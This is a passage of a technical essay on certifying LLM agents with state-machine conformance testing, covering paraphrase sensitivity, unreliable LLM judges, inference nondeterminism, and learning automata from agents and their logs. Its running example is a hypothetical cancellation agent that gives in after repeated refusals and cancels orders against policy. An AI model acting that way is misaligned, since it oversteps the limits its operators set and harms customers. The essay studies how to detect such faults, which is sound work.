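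*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) found much smaller effects on single tool calls. Typos and paraphrases in the request or the tool descriptions lowered each of 21 models' scores by less than five percentage points on average. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined synonyms, reordered details, paraphrases, irrelevant additions and mid-task corrections. The success rate of an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 96.9% to 88.1%.

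*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on the decision most like the cancellation agent's, which is whether to act or ask first. On 16 paraphrased scenarios, the models made the same decision as on the originals in 81.3% to 100% of trials. But in 11 of the 160 combinations of model and paraphrase, the share of trials in which the model chose to act shifted by at least 60 percentage points. Across five equivalent formats for the same choice, the largest shift was 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

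These scenarios left the right decision to judgment. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled each case, they stayed at 97.0% to 98.8% accuracy even with the facts reworded. That is encouraging for workflow agents, which usually have written policies. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also found that three frontier models' clinical choices were not very sensitive to rewording. The amount of rewording was almost uncorrelated with how often the choice changed (rank correlation 0.046). The choices changed sharply only when the researchers reversed what the patient wanted.

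Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. *SecJev* (2026) tested small models for security decisions on 1,400 pairs of original and paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it turned 15 to 38 correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model's size. Changing the order of the answer options altered 1.2% to 2.6% of answers. For a complete suite, every misread wording is a fault, even if such changes would barely affect a benchmark score.

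Suppose an agent misreads 2% of the ways in which customers ask to cancel. A tester who tries one wording at random has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and needs 149 random wordings for a 95% chance of finding it. The 2026 paper *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* lists seven kinds of rewriting that could supply more wordings. These include paraphrases, changes in length and different framings, and should leave the correct answer unchanged. If all 149 wordings pass, the tester has good statistical evidence that the agent misreads few requests like those in the sample. That evidence covers only one input in one state, so it does not make the test suite complete.

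Rewording the developer's prompt can also change an agent's output. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), 60% of one model's runs in an education scenario included a statement that the model needed an instruction. One rewording of the prompt lowered that share to 0%, and another raised it to 100%. A developer who rewords the prompt after certification therefore has a new implementation to test.

### Restricting what the model can read

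A developer can limit the agent to a finite set of inputs. The shop could replace the text box with four buttons, and the cancellation table would cover everything a customer could send. Alternatively, the harness could translate each message into a label and pass only the label to the model. All wordings with the same label would have the same effect, but the harness could choose the wrong label.

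*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes such an error. A harness matched phrases in each request to the steps of a task. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, the harness sometimes reported to the agent that an outstanding step was done or blocked. The agent followed that report and skipped the step, although it interpreted the same wording correctly when given the raw transcript.

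Some messages don't fit a single label. The researchers also inserted 111 requests that could refer to either of two steps, where the agent should have asked which one the user meant. When the agent worked from the raw transcript, it went ahead with a booking for 31 of them. The set of labels therefore needs one for ambiguous messages, with a clarifying question as the correct output.

Even with buttons, the model reads what its tools return. The tester can treat the database as part of the implementation, which makes its replies internal, or treat each reply as an input. In the second case, the table needs entries for events such as a timeout. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of a model's first tool call with an error, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average. The cancellation table has no input for a timeout, so a certificate based on that table would not cover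 what the agent does after a timeout.

### Labelling what the agent does

The tester also has to label outputs, for example by deciding whether "I can take care of that, shall I go ahead?" counts as ask-confirm. A wrong label can make a correct agent fail or let a faulty one pass.

False alarms become common in a long suite. The smallest W-method suite for the cancellation agent has 62 outputs. If the labeller has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, a correct agent has only a 54% chance of passing. The suite for k = 2 has 1,632 outputs, so the same error rate would produce about 16 wrong labels on average.

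Strict rules can do much worse than that. Pochampally used a rule that accepted a tool call only if every argument exactly matched the expected one. It accepted 600 of 1,011 calls, while two human reviewers estimated from a sample that about 94% to 96% of the calls carried out the intended action. Most of the mismatches were differences in formatting. When two language models sorted free-text answers into decisions, they agreed on 85.3% of the answers.

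A person can review every failed test and dismiss the false alarms, but this review misses faults that a wrong label has hidden. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same limit. It audits 150 runs that benchmarks scored as failures, so it can find runs that actually succeeded, but not failures that benchmarks scored as successes.

One wrong label can hide a fault. For example, only one of the suite's 62 outputs reveals the fault in the agent that keeps a cancellation pending after the caller identifies themselves again. It is the last output of iciy, where the agent produces cancelled instead of the expected nothing-pending. If the agent also writes "You're all set, there's nothing left to do", a labeller who reads only the chat might record nothing-pending, and the agent would pass the whole suite.

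Many testers use a language model as the labeller. Im's judge missed nearly all the forbidden database writes, and other judges have also performed poorly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell real successes from failures that looked like successes in customer-service runs. No configuration scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification.

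Measuring a judge's accuracy beforehand is of limited help because the accuracy depends on the agent being judged. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 versions of a coding agent. The judges accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent. In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignored. Correcting the coding judges' verdicts using their error rates on an agent's previous version raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. For a complete suite, the tester would need a judge that correctly labels the outputs of every agent in the fault domain, including agents that nobody has built.

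Letting code compute the labels is safer where possible. Gupta checks the final state of the database, for example whether a flight reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. The cancellation agent's output *cancelled* can come from the database in the same way. For *ask-ID* and *ask-confirm*, the developer could make the model choose from a fixed list of reply types and let the harness write the message.

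Exact labels still leave out details. An agent that cancels the wrong order also produces the output "cancelled". Adding the order number to the output would expose the error, but the customer names the order in one message and says "yes" in a later one, so the correct output depends on an earlier input. In Huang and Peleska's machines, each output function can use only the current input, and Huang and Peleska leave functions that use earlier inputs to future work. The tester could make each order number part of the state, but this would make the specification much larger.

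### Labels that are too fine or too coarse

A cautious tester might treat every wording as a separate input. Suppose logging out is a button, but the tester uses several wordings for each of i, c and y. W still needs only one wording of c and one of y, so the formula gives these numbers of sequences:

| Wordings of each message | Inputs | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 126 | 510 |
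| 10 | 31 | 192 | 5,958 | 184,704 |
| 100 | 301 | 1,812 | 545,418 | 164,170,824 |

With no extra states, even 100 wordings are practical to test. With extra states, the tester can remove most of the test sequences by using one standard wording for each label in the middle of a test and trying the others only as the last input before W. For 100 wordings and k = 2, this leaves 38,052 sequences. Huang and Peleska use a similar reduction for inputs that are known to lead to the same state. The shorter suite is complete only if the standard wordings can reach every state of the agent. It could miss an agent that gives in only when the caller rephrases the request each time.

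Labels that are too coarse can instead make a deterministic agent look random. Suppose the input label i covers every attempt to identify oneself, with a right or wrong zip code, and the output label acknowledged covers both "You're verified" and "I couldn't find that account". The tester sends a correct zip code in one session and a wrong one in another. The log records i, acknowledged both times, but the correct code leaves the agent in V and the wrong one leaves it in U. When the tester then sends c, the agent asks for confirmation in the first session and for identification in the second. Both responses are correct, but the log has different outputs for the same inputs.

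This breaks the W-method's proof, which relies on determinism. The tester can repair the abstraction by giving correct and incorrect identification their own labels. Some algorithms that learn state machines from a system's responses make such distinctions automatically. The algorithm in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) keeps a finite set of inputs and adds to it when a counterexample shows that the set is too small. It provably finishes under certain assumptions, but it relies on an oracle that can tell whether the learned machine is completely right. For an agent, such an oracle would have to answer the same question that conformance testing is meant to answer.

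When a log shows different outputs for the same input labels, the tester can replay the exact text from the same starting point. If each text always gets the same response, the labels were too coarse. If the same text gets different responses and the reset works, the agent itself is random, and finer message labels will not help.

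## Testing an agent that answers differently each time

Language models usually pick each token by a random draw, so an agent can pass a test and later fail the same one. Suppose the cancellation agent should drop a pending request when the caller identifies themselves again, but keeps it in one session out of a hundred. A single run of the W-method's test for this fault, iciy, has a 99% chance of passing, and if it passes, the tester records the transition as correct. The completeness proof assumes a deterministic agent, so it does not cover this one.

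Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace where the variation enters. The model converts its context into a probability for each possible next token, and a decoder draws one using a pseudo-random number generator. If the generator's state is fixed too, along with the model, the context and the numerical details of the computation, the reply is an ordinary function of its inputs. A tester can therefore treat the agent as a machine with several possible responses, or try to fix everything that makes it vary. (If the variation comes only from labels that are too coarse, finer labels will remove it.)

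### Machines with several possible responses

In a nondeterministic machine, one input in one state can have several outcomes. *Adaptive Homing is in P* (2015) defines such a machine by a relation that lists every permitted combination of state, input, output and next state. For example, the shop might allow its agent two responses to a cancellation request in state V. The agent can output ask-confirm and move to state P, or output ask-which, to find out which order the customer means, and stay in V.

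This machine is observable, meaning that the state, the input and the output together determine the next state. The tester cannot predict the response but knows from it which state the agent should be in. But the fixed sequence ic no longer always leads to P. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* restricts the state cover to sequences that always reach the same state, and no such sequence reaches P here. An adaptive test can reach P by repeating c until the agent produces ask-confirm.

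Random faults are often not observable, because the same output can lead to different states. Suppose the agent always asks for confirmation but fails to record the pending request in 5% of sessions, so it moves to P or V with the same output. Van den Bos and Vaandrager (2020) note in *State Identification for Labeled Transition Systems with Inputs and Outputs* that a standard construction turns any nondeterministic machine into an observable one whose states are sets of the old states, such as "P or V". A "yes" from the customer then reveals which of the two it was. The new machine can be much larger, because six states have 63 non-empty sets, and the tester's state bound must allow for them.

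The tester also needs a reason to believe that a response that has not appeared cannot appear. In classical theory, the tester assumes that every possible response to a test will appear if the test is repeated often enough. This is usually called the complete testing assumption. The W-method then still works for an observable implementation of a deterministic specification. If the implementation passes, every possible response to every test is correct. Each tested sequence therefore has only one possible output and leads to only one state, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

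Without the assumption, some states can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose one state always answers a cancellation request with ask-ID, while another answers with either ask-ID or a transfer to a human, and the two are otherwise alike. Van den Bos and Vaandrager call such states compatible, because the difference would not show if the system always answered with ask-ID during testing. A language model samples its responses at random rather than adversarially, but testing can still miss a very rare response. For incompatible states, van den Bos and Vaandrager generated adaptive tests that distinguished at least 99% of the pairs in five groups of academic and industrial models.

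### The W-method for nondeterministic and weighted automata

Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method itself. Their automata accept or reject a sequence of letters, and a nondeterministic automaton accepts if at least one of its possible runs ends in an accepting state. One example accepts every sequence of a's and b's whose third-last letter is a. It has four states:

- q₀ is the initial state, and either letter can leave the automaton there.
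- On an a, the automaton can also move from q₀ to q₁, in effect guessing that this is the third-last letter.
- The next two letters lead to q₂ and then to q₃, which accepts.

A deterministic automaton for the same task has to track every set of states that this one could be in, which takes eight states.

The new state cover needs only enough sequences that each of those eight reachable sets is a union of sets the sequences reach. Here the sequences ε, a, ab and abb reach {q₀}, {q₀, q₁}, {q₀, q₂} and {q₀, q₃} respectively, and unions of these four sets give all eight.

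The characterisation set becomes a state characteriser, which must distinguish any two sets of states that behave differently, even sets that no sequence reaches. In the example, ε, a, aa and aaa are enough, because the automaton accepts ε only from sets that contain q₃, a only from sets that contain q₂, aa only from sets that contain q₁, and aaa only from sets that contain q₀.

The suite has the same three-part form as before and contains 24 sequences for k = 0. If the automaton's answer depends on the letter n places before the last, the suite grows with n², whereas the deterministic version has 2^(n+1) states to cover.

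In a weighted automaton, each transition has a number, and the automaton outputs a total instead of accepting or rejecting. After any sequence it is in a configuration, which assigns a weight to each state. The state cover can leave out a sequence if adding and subtracting multiples of the configurations already covered gives that sequence's configuration. In a weighted version of the example, the configuration after ab equals twice the one after ε, minus twice the one after a, plus the one after aa, so the cover can leave out ab. The characteriser is also simpler to check, because two configurations behave alike exactly when their difference gives zero on every sequence. This suite has 24 sequences too.

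The fault domain contains every automaton in which each reachable configuration is a combination of configurations reached by a sequence from the cover followed by at most k letters. The combinations are unions for nondeterministic automata and weighted sums for weighted ones. This condition resembles Vaandrager and Melse's depth limit. In the nondeterministic example with k = 0, the domain includes no deterministic automaton with more than four states.

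For an agent, the difficulty is getting the answer to each test. Kocsis and colleagues assume that whether an automaton accepts a sequence is a fixed fact that the tester can observe. For the shop, the tester must determine whether a given conversation can ever end in a cancellation. One session that ends this way settles the question, but no number of other sessions can prove that a cancellation is impossible, and the tester needs that proof for every action the policy forbids. Kocsis and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work by Petrenko and Yevtushenko, in which each run may give a different output and the tester may have to repeat a test.

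The theory also covers probabilistic automata, but it does not yet give a usable test for probabilities estimated from samples. The suite requires the exact distribution of outputs for each test, and Kocsis and colleagues say that estimated distributions need further analysis. Suppose the specification calls for ask-which in 30% of sessions, and the agent produces it in 312 of 1,000. The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent passes, or how closely an agent that nearly matches the specification in every test will follow it in longer conversations. Small errors can also grow when combined. If the three quantities in the weighted sum for ab were each wrong by 0.01, the result could be wrong by 0.05.

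### The cost of repeating every test

A tester who cannot observe every possible response can still calculate how likely a rare one is to appear. If a wrong response has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, a tester needs 299 runs of a single test to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the wrong response.

Testing a whole suite takes more runs per test. The formula for the cancellation agent with k = 2 gives 510 tests. If each test had its own response that occurred 1% of the time, and the tester ran each test 299 times, about 25 of those responses would probably never appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing all of them, the tester can divide the 5% risk of missing any equally among the tests, which allows each test a risk of about 0.0098%. This takes 919 runs of each test, or 468,690 in all.

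| Probability of the response | Runs for one test | Runs of each of 510 tests | Total runs for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88 | 44,880 |
| 1% | 299 | 919 | 468,690 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,226 | 4,705,260 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,297 | 47,071,470 |

After removing duplicate tests and those that are prefixes of others, 320 tests remain, and each needs 873 runs. These runs contain about 1.4 million inputs and would take 33 days at two seconds per reply. The smallest suite, which assumes no extra states, has 20 tests that need 597 runs each and would take about 21 hours.

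These numbers depend on repeated runs of the same test being independent and on p staying the same. Dividing the risk among different tests does not require those tests to be independent of one another. A fixed random seed or a cache of stored replies would make all 919 runs copies of one run. Testing only at night could also mislead the tester if the agent behaves differently when its servers are busy.

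Some rare responses may also occur only after others. If a fault appears only after the agent makes three unusual choices, each with a 10% probability once the previous one has been made, it appears in 0.1% of runs. Testers then need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The result is a statistical claim rather than a complete one. A tester who sees no wrong response can say that the procedure had at least a 95% chance of exposing all the responses that occur in 1% or more of runs. This does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being correct. A fault that occurs in 0.1% of runs of one test has a 40% chance of not appearing in any of the 919 runs, but a shop with 10,000 such conversations a day would see it about ten times daily. The W-method's conclusion about untested sequences also depends on every tested response being exactly right, so a 1% limit on faults in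 each test does not put a 1% limit on faults in longer conversations.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Replies still vary in practice even when testers remove the random draw by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much the draw favours the most probable tokens, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". At that rate, a tester would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing "New York City" at least once.

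The cause is how computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the sum back to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and servers change that order depending on how many requests they process together in a batch. Repeating the same computation on the same batch gives the same result, but a customer can't control who else is using the server. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

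Changes in the batch can affect an agent's actions as well as its wording. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that such changes altered the model's tool call for 2 of 188 queries. Across their experiments on one GPU, two runs of the same request, batched with different requests, produced identical text only 52.59% of the time. On one type of GPU, replies varied even when the request ran alone. At the 280th step of one reply, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token ahead.

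Above temperature zero, the same rounding differences change the probabilities the decoder samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding should therefore affect an agent less when its policy clearly settles a decision than when it doesn't.

### Making replies reproducible

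The most direct solution is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With Thinking Machines Lab's modified code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds this into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and adds a seed for each request that determines the random noise used in choosing tokens. The same input and seed therefore give the same reply even above temperature zero.

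Later systems try to reduce the overhead. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, process each prompt alone and then generate replies in a batch padded to a fixed size, which lets them keep most of the standard fast code. Qi and colleagues fix the dimensions of the computation for the requests that need protection, while processing them alongside others. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the higher precision of 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the nondeterminism that the usual 16-bit formats cause.

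In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in two configurations each. On the model Gemma3-4B, all four configurations sometimes gave different token scores for the same text. On Llama3.1-8B, the scores from three of the four matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed while the model wrote a reply and scores computed when it read the same reply as part of a prompt. Agents depend on such matches because their earlier replies become part of the prompt at each new turn. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and a small change in scores often leaves the chosen token the same. Their own engine comes with a computer-checked proof that batching and caching do not affect the scores, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

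| Work | Reproducibility in its tests | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 of 1,000 answers identical | 42 seconds instead of 26 for a set of 1,000 requests |
| LMSYS | 1 distinct output in 50 trials, compared with up to 18 in normal mode | 34% slower on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32 of 32 prompts gave the same output alone and in a batch, on each of three models | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode |
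| Qi and colleagues | all outputs identical when the rest of the batch changed | 5% to 7% slower than standard vLLM |
| Qin and colleagues | 5,488 of 5,488 score comparisons identical | slower than standard vLLM, but faster than its deterministic mode |

These guarantees apply to a fixed installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, software version, number format and number of GPUs that share the model. A developer who runs an open model can hold all of these constant, but one who uses a model through an API usually cannot.

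OpenAI's 2023 documentation offered a seed on a "best effort" basis, and a fingerprint that changed with the serving configuration. It said that replies could differ even when both matched, and Microsoft described such variation as "not uncommon". A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the older interface now marks the seed as deprecated and the newer one lacks it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, may reject requests that set a temperature. Testers of agents built on such models generally have to repeat their tests.

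### What a fixed function leaves open

If the agent's replies are reproducible, the tester is testing a fixed function, so one run of each test is enough. The k = 2 suite then drops from 279,360 runs back to 320, and a developer can replay any failure exactly.

But the function's input is the agent's entire context. In Qin and colleagues' engine, each set of scores depends on the configuration and on every token in the request so far. Reproducibility does not reduce the number of states such an agent can have. The agent that gives in after 20 refusals can do so the same way every time, and the tester still needs k = 19 to catch it with the W-method. Reproducible replies can also be wrong, and Qin and colleagues say explicitly that their definition does not require correctness.

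Fixing the seed also turns some random faults into faults that depend on wording. Suppose an agent mishandles a cancellation request in 1% of sessions. With a fixed seed, it might instead mishandle about 1% of the possible wordings, and do so every time. Repeating one wording 299 times would then reveal nothing after the first run, so the tester would need 299 different wordings to get similar evidence. A single run per label is enough only if the harness also limits the model's input.

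The live agent has to use the same seed as the tested one. If the tester uses seed 42 and the shop picks a new seed for every customer, the certificate covers only one of the many machines that customers will use. A seed also has no effect on anything outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it cannot keep a web page or a database row unchanged, so the tester still has to restore the environment before each test.

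### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to one implementation, which includes the model version, prompts, tools, harness and settings. If the certificate relies on reproducible replies, the implementation also includes the GPUs and serving software. Changing any of these creates a new implementation, and the old results do not show that the new one conforms. The developer has to run the test suite again, but can reuse the same suite as long as the specification and the assumed fault domain stay the same.

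Developers often cannot choose when this happens. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire from its API on November 30 and recommended moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it had released two days earlier. That gave developers 61 days to switch. Running the repeated k = 2 suite one session at a time would take 33 of those days, not counting the time needed to fix any faults.

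A new model can also change the workflow in less obvious ways. Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5. A harness that keeps the same token limit would therefore start summarising earlier in the conversation.

An agent's behavior can change even when its model and prompt stay the same, if another company runs part of its harness. In October 2026, Anthropic changed the web-fetching tool in its hosted agent service to open only addresses that have already appeared in the session, such as in a user's message or a search result. An agent that used to open an address from its instructions would now get an error.

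A developer can record every known version in the certificate and check for changes before each session, but this misses a provider's unannounced changes. If the agent's replies are reproducible, replaying a few saved conversations every day would catch many of these, because even one different token shows a change. Detection is harder when replies are sampled, because a different answer may be ordinary variation, and the developer needs many runs to tell whether the agent has changed.

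## Inferring a state machine from a running agent

Certification requires a specification and an upper bound on the number of states the agent has, and many developers have neither. Their policy is a few pages of prose in a prompt. But the agent is already running, so a program might be able to infer its state machine by querying it or reading its logs.

An inferred machine mostly fails as a specification because it describes what the agent does, including its mistakes. If a retail agent cancels orders before asking for confirmation, the inferred machine includes that transition, and the agent would pass a test suite built from the machine. Lin and colleagues, who infer a model of each agent by chatting with it, say that such a model "cannot judge correctness itself". A person can still read the inferred machine and correct it, which may be easier than writing one from scratch. A developer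 can also use the inferred machine as the specification for the agent's next version, and a pass would then mean that the new agent behaves like the model of the old one.

The state limit looks more promising. If a program reports that the agent has 18 states, the tester could set the limit at 18, but whether that is justified depends on how the program arrived at that number.

### Learning a machine by experiment

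In active automata learning, an algorithm chooses input sequences, sends them to a system and builds a state machine from the outputs. Researchers have used it to learn models of network protocols, smart cards and the version-control system Git, according to Kruger and colleagues. The classic algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) describes the two kinds of query that L* needs answered. A membership query is about a single input sequence. The answer is yes or no in Angluin's version, but for a Mealy machine it is the outputs, which a tester can get by sending the sequence in a fresh session. An equivalence query checks whether the machine the algorithm has proposed, called its hypothesis, behaves the same as the system. The answer is either a confirmation or a counterexample, an input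 sequence on which the two differ.

Suppose L* starts on the cancellation agent knowing only its four inputs. It records how a fresh agent responds to each input, then does the same after each one-input conversation. After c, y or x, the agent responds like a fresh one. After i, the agent answers a cancellation request with ask-confirm instead of ask-ID, so the algorithm adds a new state and tries conversations that extend i. One of them, ic, produces a third pattern of responses, and extending ic produces no new patterns.

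| Conversation so far | Response to c | Response to y |
|---|---|---|
| none, c, y, x, ix, icx | ask-ID | nothing-pending |
| i, ii, iy, ici, icy | ask-confirm | nothing-pending |
| ic, icc | ask-confirm | cancelled |

(The responses to i and x are the same in every row.) Each row becomes a state, and the hypothesis is exactly the cancellation table. Building this hypothesis took 40 sessions and 124 inputs.

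An agent that gives in after one refusal answers an unidentified caller's second cancellation request with ask-confirm, so the conversation c now belongs in the same row as i. The resulting hypothesis has three states, and anyone who has asked to cancel counts as verified. This is nearly right, but a stray "yes" resets the agent's count of refusals, so the sequence cyc ends in ask-ID instead of the predicted ask-confirm. Given that counterexample, L* finds that the agent responds differently to yc after c than after i. It then splits the row and arrives at the correct four-state machine.

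### The circular step

Nobody can directly answer an equivalence query about a black box. According to Kocsis and colleagues, the common substitute is conformance testing. The tester treats the hypothesis as a specification, builds a test suite from it and runs the suite on the agent. A failed test is a counterexample. If every test passes, the algorithm stops and returns the hypothesis.

The tester hoped to get a state limit from the learned machine, but confirming that machine with a complete suite requires already having a limit. For the agent that gives in after one refusal, the W-method's suite contains cyc for k = 1 but not for k = 0, so with k = 0 learning would stop at the wrong three-state machine.

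*CacheQuery* (2019), which learns the rules that determine what a processor keeps in fast memory, states the guarantee as a theorem. If the system passes a suite that is complete for m states, then either the hypothesis is correct or the system has more than m states. An engineer may have reasons from the hardware to think that a processor has at most m states, but a tester has to worry that an agent with an open-ended context has more.

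The first hypothesis learned from the agent that gives in after 20 refusals is the cancellation table itself, and no W-method suite with k below 19 refutes it. A tester who allowed for two extra states would therefore get a three-state machine that matches the policy, even though the agent violates it.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote the L* algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that it always stops if the system is a finite state machine and every counterexample is genuine. They also proved that the result never has more states than the smallest correct machine. To prove that the result is correct, they needed the further assumption that equivalence queries confirm only correct hypotheses.

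A learned machine gives a lower bound on the agent's number of states, but the tester needs an upper bound. If L* finds 18 states in a deterministic agent, the agent has at least 18.

In their own demonstration, Mascherbauer and Aichernig learned a simple machine over the letters a and b, using 500 random ten-letter sequences in place of each equivalence query. They found two counterexamples and ended with a four-state machine. Random tests can miss a difference, so their correctness theorem did not apply. They could still show that the result was right because they already had a four-state machine for the same behaviour, and by another of their theorems, a learned machine of the same size must be identical to it. This check isn't available for an agent's context because nobody already has such a machine for it.

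Kruger and colleagues say that checking hypotheses also takes most of the interactions with the system, and that learning a complete model of a large real-world system often takes more than a day. In the example, building the hypothesis took 40 sessions, while the W-method's suite for k = 2 has 320 tests.

If the agent's replies to the same input vary, even a membership query has no single answer. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) adapts L\* to such systems by sampling. It proves that the hypothesis converges to the right structure only in the limit, so a tester cannot know from any finite number of samples that the current hypothesis has that structure.

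### What random testing can promise

A tester can do without the state limit by accepting a weaker guarantee. In place of a complete suite, the tester draws conversations at random from some distribution and compares the agent's outputs with the hypothesis. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives Angluin's formula for the number of conversations needed to check the i-th hypothesis:

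qᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2), rounded up.

Here ε is the share of conversations on which the final machine may be wrong, and δ is the risk that it is wrong on more than that. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of conversations passes q independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). For the i-th hypothesis, tested on qᵢ conversations, this is at most δ/2ⁱ. The risks for all the hypotheses add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

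For a 5% risk, the formula gives these numbers of conversations:

| Share that may be wrong (ε) | First hypothesis | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 369 | 439 | 993 |
| 0.1% | 3,689 | 4,383 | 9,928 |
| 0.01% | 36,889 | 43,821 | 99,273 |

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a tester could check a hypothesis about an agent with a million states using the same number of test sequences as for the three-state table. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) applies the same formula to ordinary programs; PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) proves the guarantee for machines with several possible outputs, provided that the test sequences are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The guarantee covers only new sequences from that distribution.

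That condition matters a great deal for agents. Suppose the tester draws sequences of 30 inputs, choosing each of the four inputs with equal probability. The chance that a sequence contains 21 cancellation requests in a row is less than two in a trillion. On such sequences, the three-state table very closely approximates the agent that gives in after 20 refusals. The guarantee therefore holds, but it provides almost no assurance about how the agent will treat a customer who keeps asking.

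If the samples come from real customers' conversations, ε is more useful because it bounds the share of such conversations that the machine describes wrongly. It would still not cover a customer who had heard that persistence works, because that customer's messages would not come from the same distribution as last month's logs.

A tester who already has a specification can also skip the learning and check the agent against the specification in random conversations. As with repeated runs of a single test, 299 random conversations without a mismatch give 95% confidence that the agent deviates in fewer than 1% of such conversations. This claim is statistically sound for a deterministic agent, and a developer might reasonably prefer it to a complete suite whose state limit nobody can justify. Many testers combine random testing with complete suites. Kruger and colleagues describe a randomised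 W-method that samples from a complete suite too large to run, so that the tests follow the structure of the hypothesis instead of being entirely random.

### Machines built from recorded runs

Developers often have thousands of logged sessions, and an algorithm can build a state machine from them without sending the agent any inputs. *Automata from Agent Traces* did this for twelve public datasets of coding, web, desktop and customer-service agents. The machines had between 7 and 43 states, and on held-out runs they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average.

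The method first labels every message, for example with the name of the tool that the agent called. It arranges the recorded label sequences in a tree, in which runs share a path until their labels differ. Then it merges all the points in the tree that come just after the same label. Finally, it drops most transitions that occurred only once.

After the merge, the machine has one state for each label plus a start state, as the researchers prove. The datasets have between 6 and 42 labels, which is why the machines have between 7 and 43 states. The airline dataset from the *τ²-Bench* family has 17 labels and gives 18 states. When the researchers relabelled it more coarsely, by who was speaking and whether the message called a tool, it had 5 labels and gave 6 states.

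Other algorithms merge by different rules, and on the airline runs they give very different counts:

| Algorithm | States | Average share of held-out steps it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EDSM | 1 | 100% |
| *Automata from Agent Traces* | 18 | 100% |
| Alergia | 23 | 99.9% |
| k-Tails, comparing one step ahead | 38 | 97.3% |
| k-Tails, comparing two steps ahead | 732 | 77.3% |
| RPNI, stopped after 120 seconds | 6,506 | 84.4% |

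The largest and smallest counts come from algorithms designed to use examples of sequences the system cannot produce. Without such examples, nothing prevents EDSM from merging any two states, and RPNI ended up close to the original tree. The agent and its runs are the same in every row, so none of these counts measures how many states the agent has. A tester who took 18 as the limit on the agent's states would be relying on a property of the list of labels.

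The small machine also discards the history that a certificate depends on. In the cancellation agent's logs, a correct session contains a customer's "yes" followed by a call to the cancellation tool. If "yes" and "hello" are both labelled "customer message", the machine has a transition from that label to the cancellation tool. It can then accept a run in which the agent cancels an order after the customer's first message. The researchers acknowledge that a run can replay successfully if each pair of neighbouring steps has appeared in the logs.

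Their results on the *τ²-Bench* datasets show the same weakness. Machines built separately from successful and failed runs had identical structure, and replaying a run on the machines predicted failure no better than chance. Other measures predicted failure much better: how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how surprising its steps were. On the telecom dataset, these gave a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machines capture some order, since they rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled runs.

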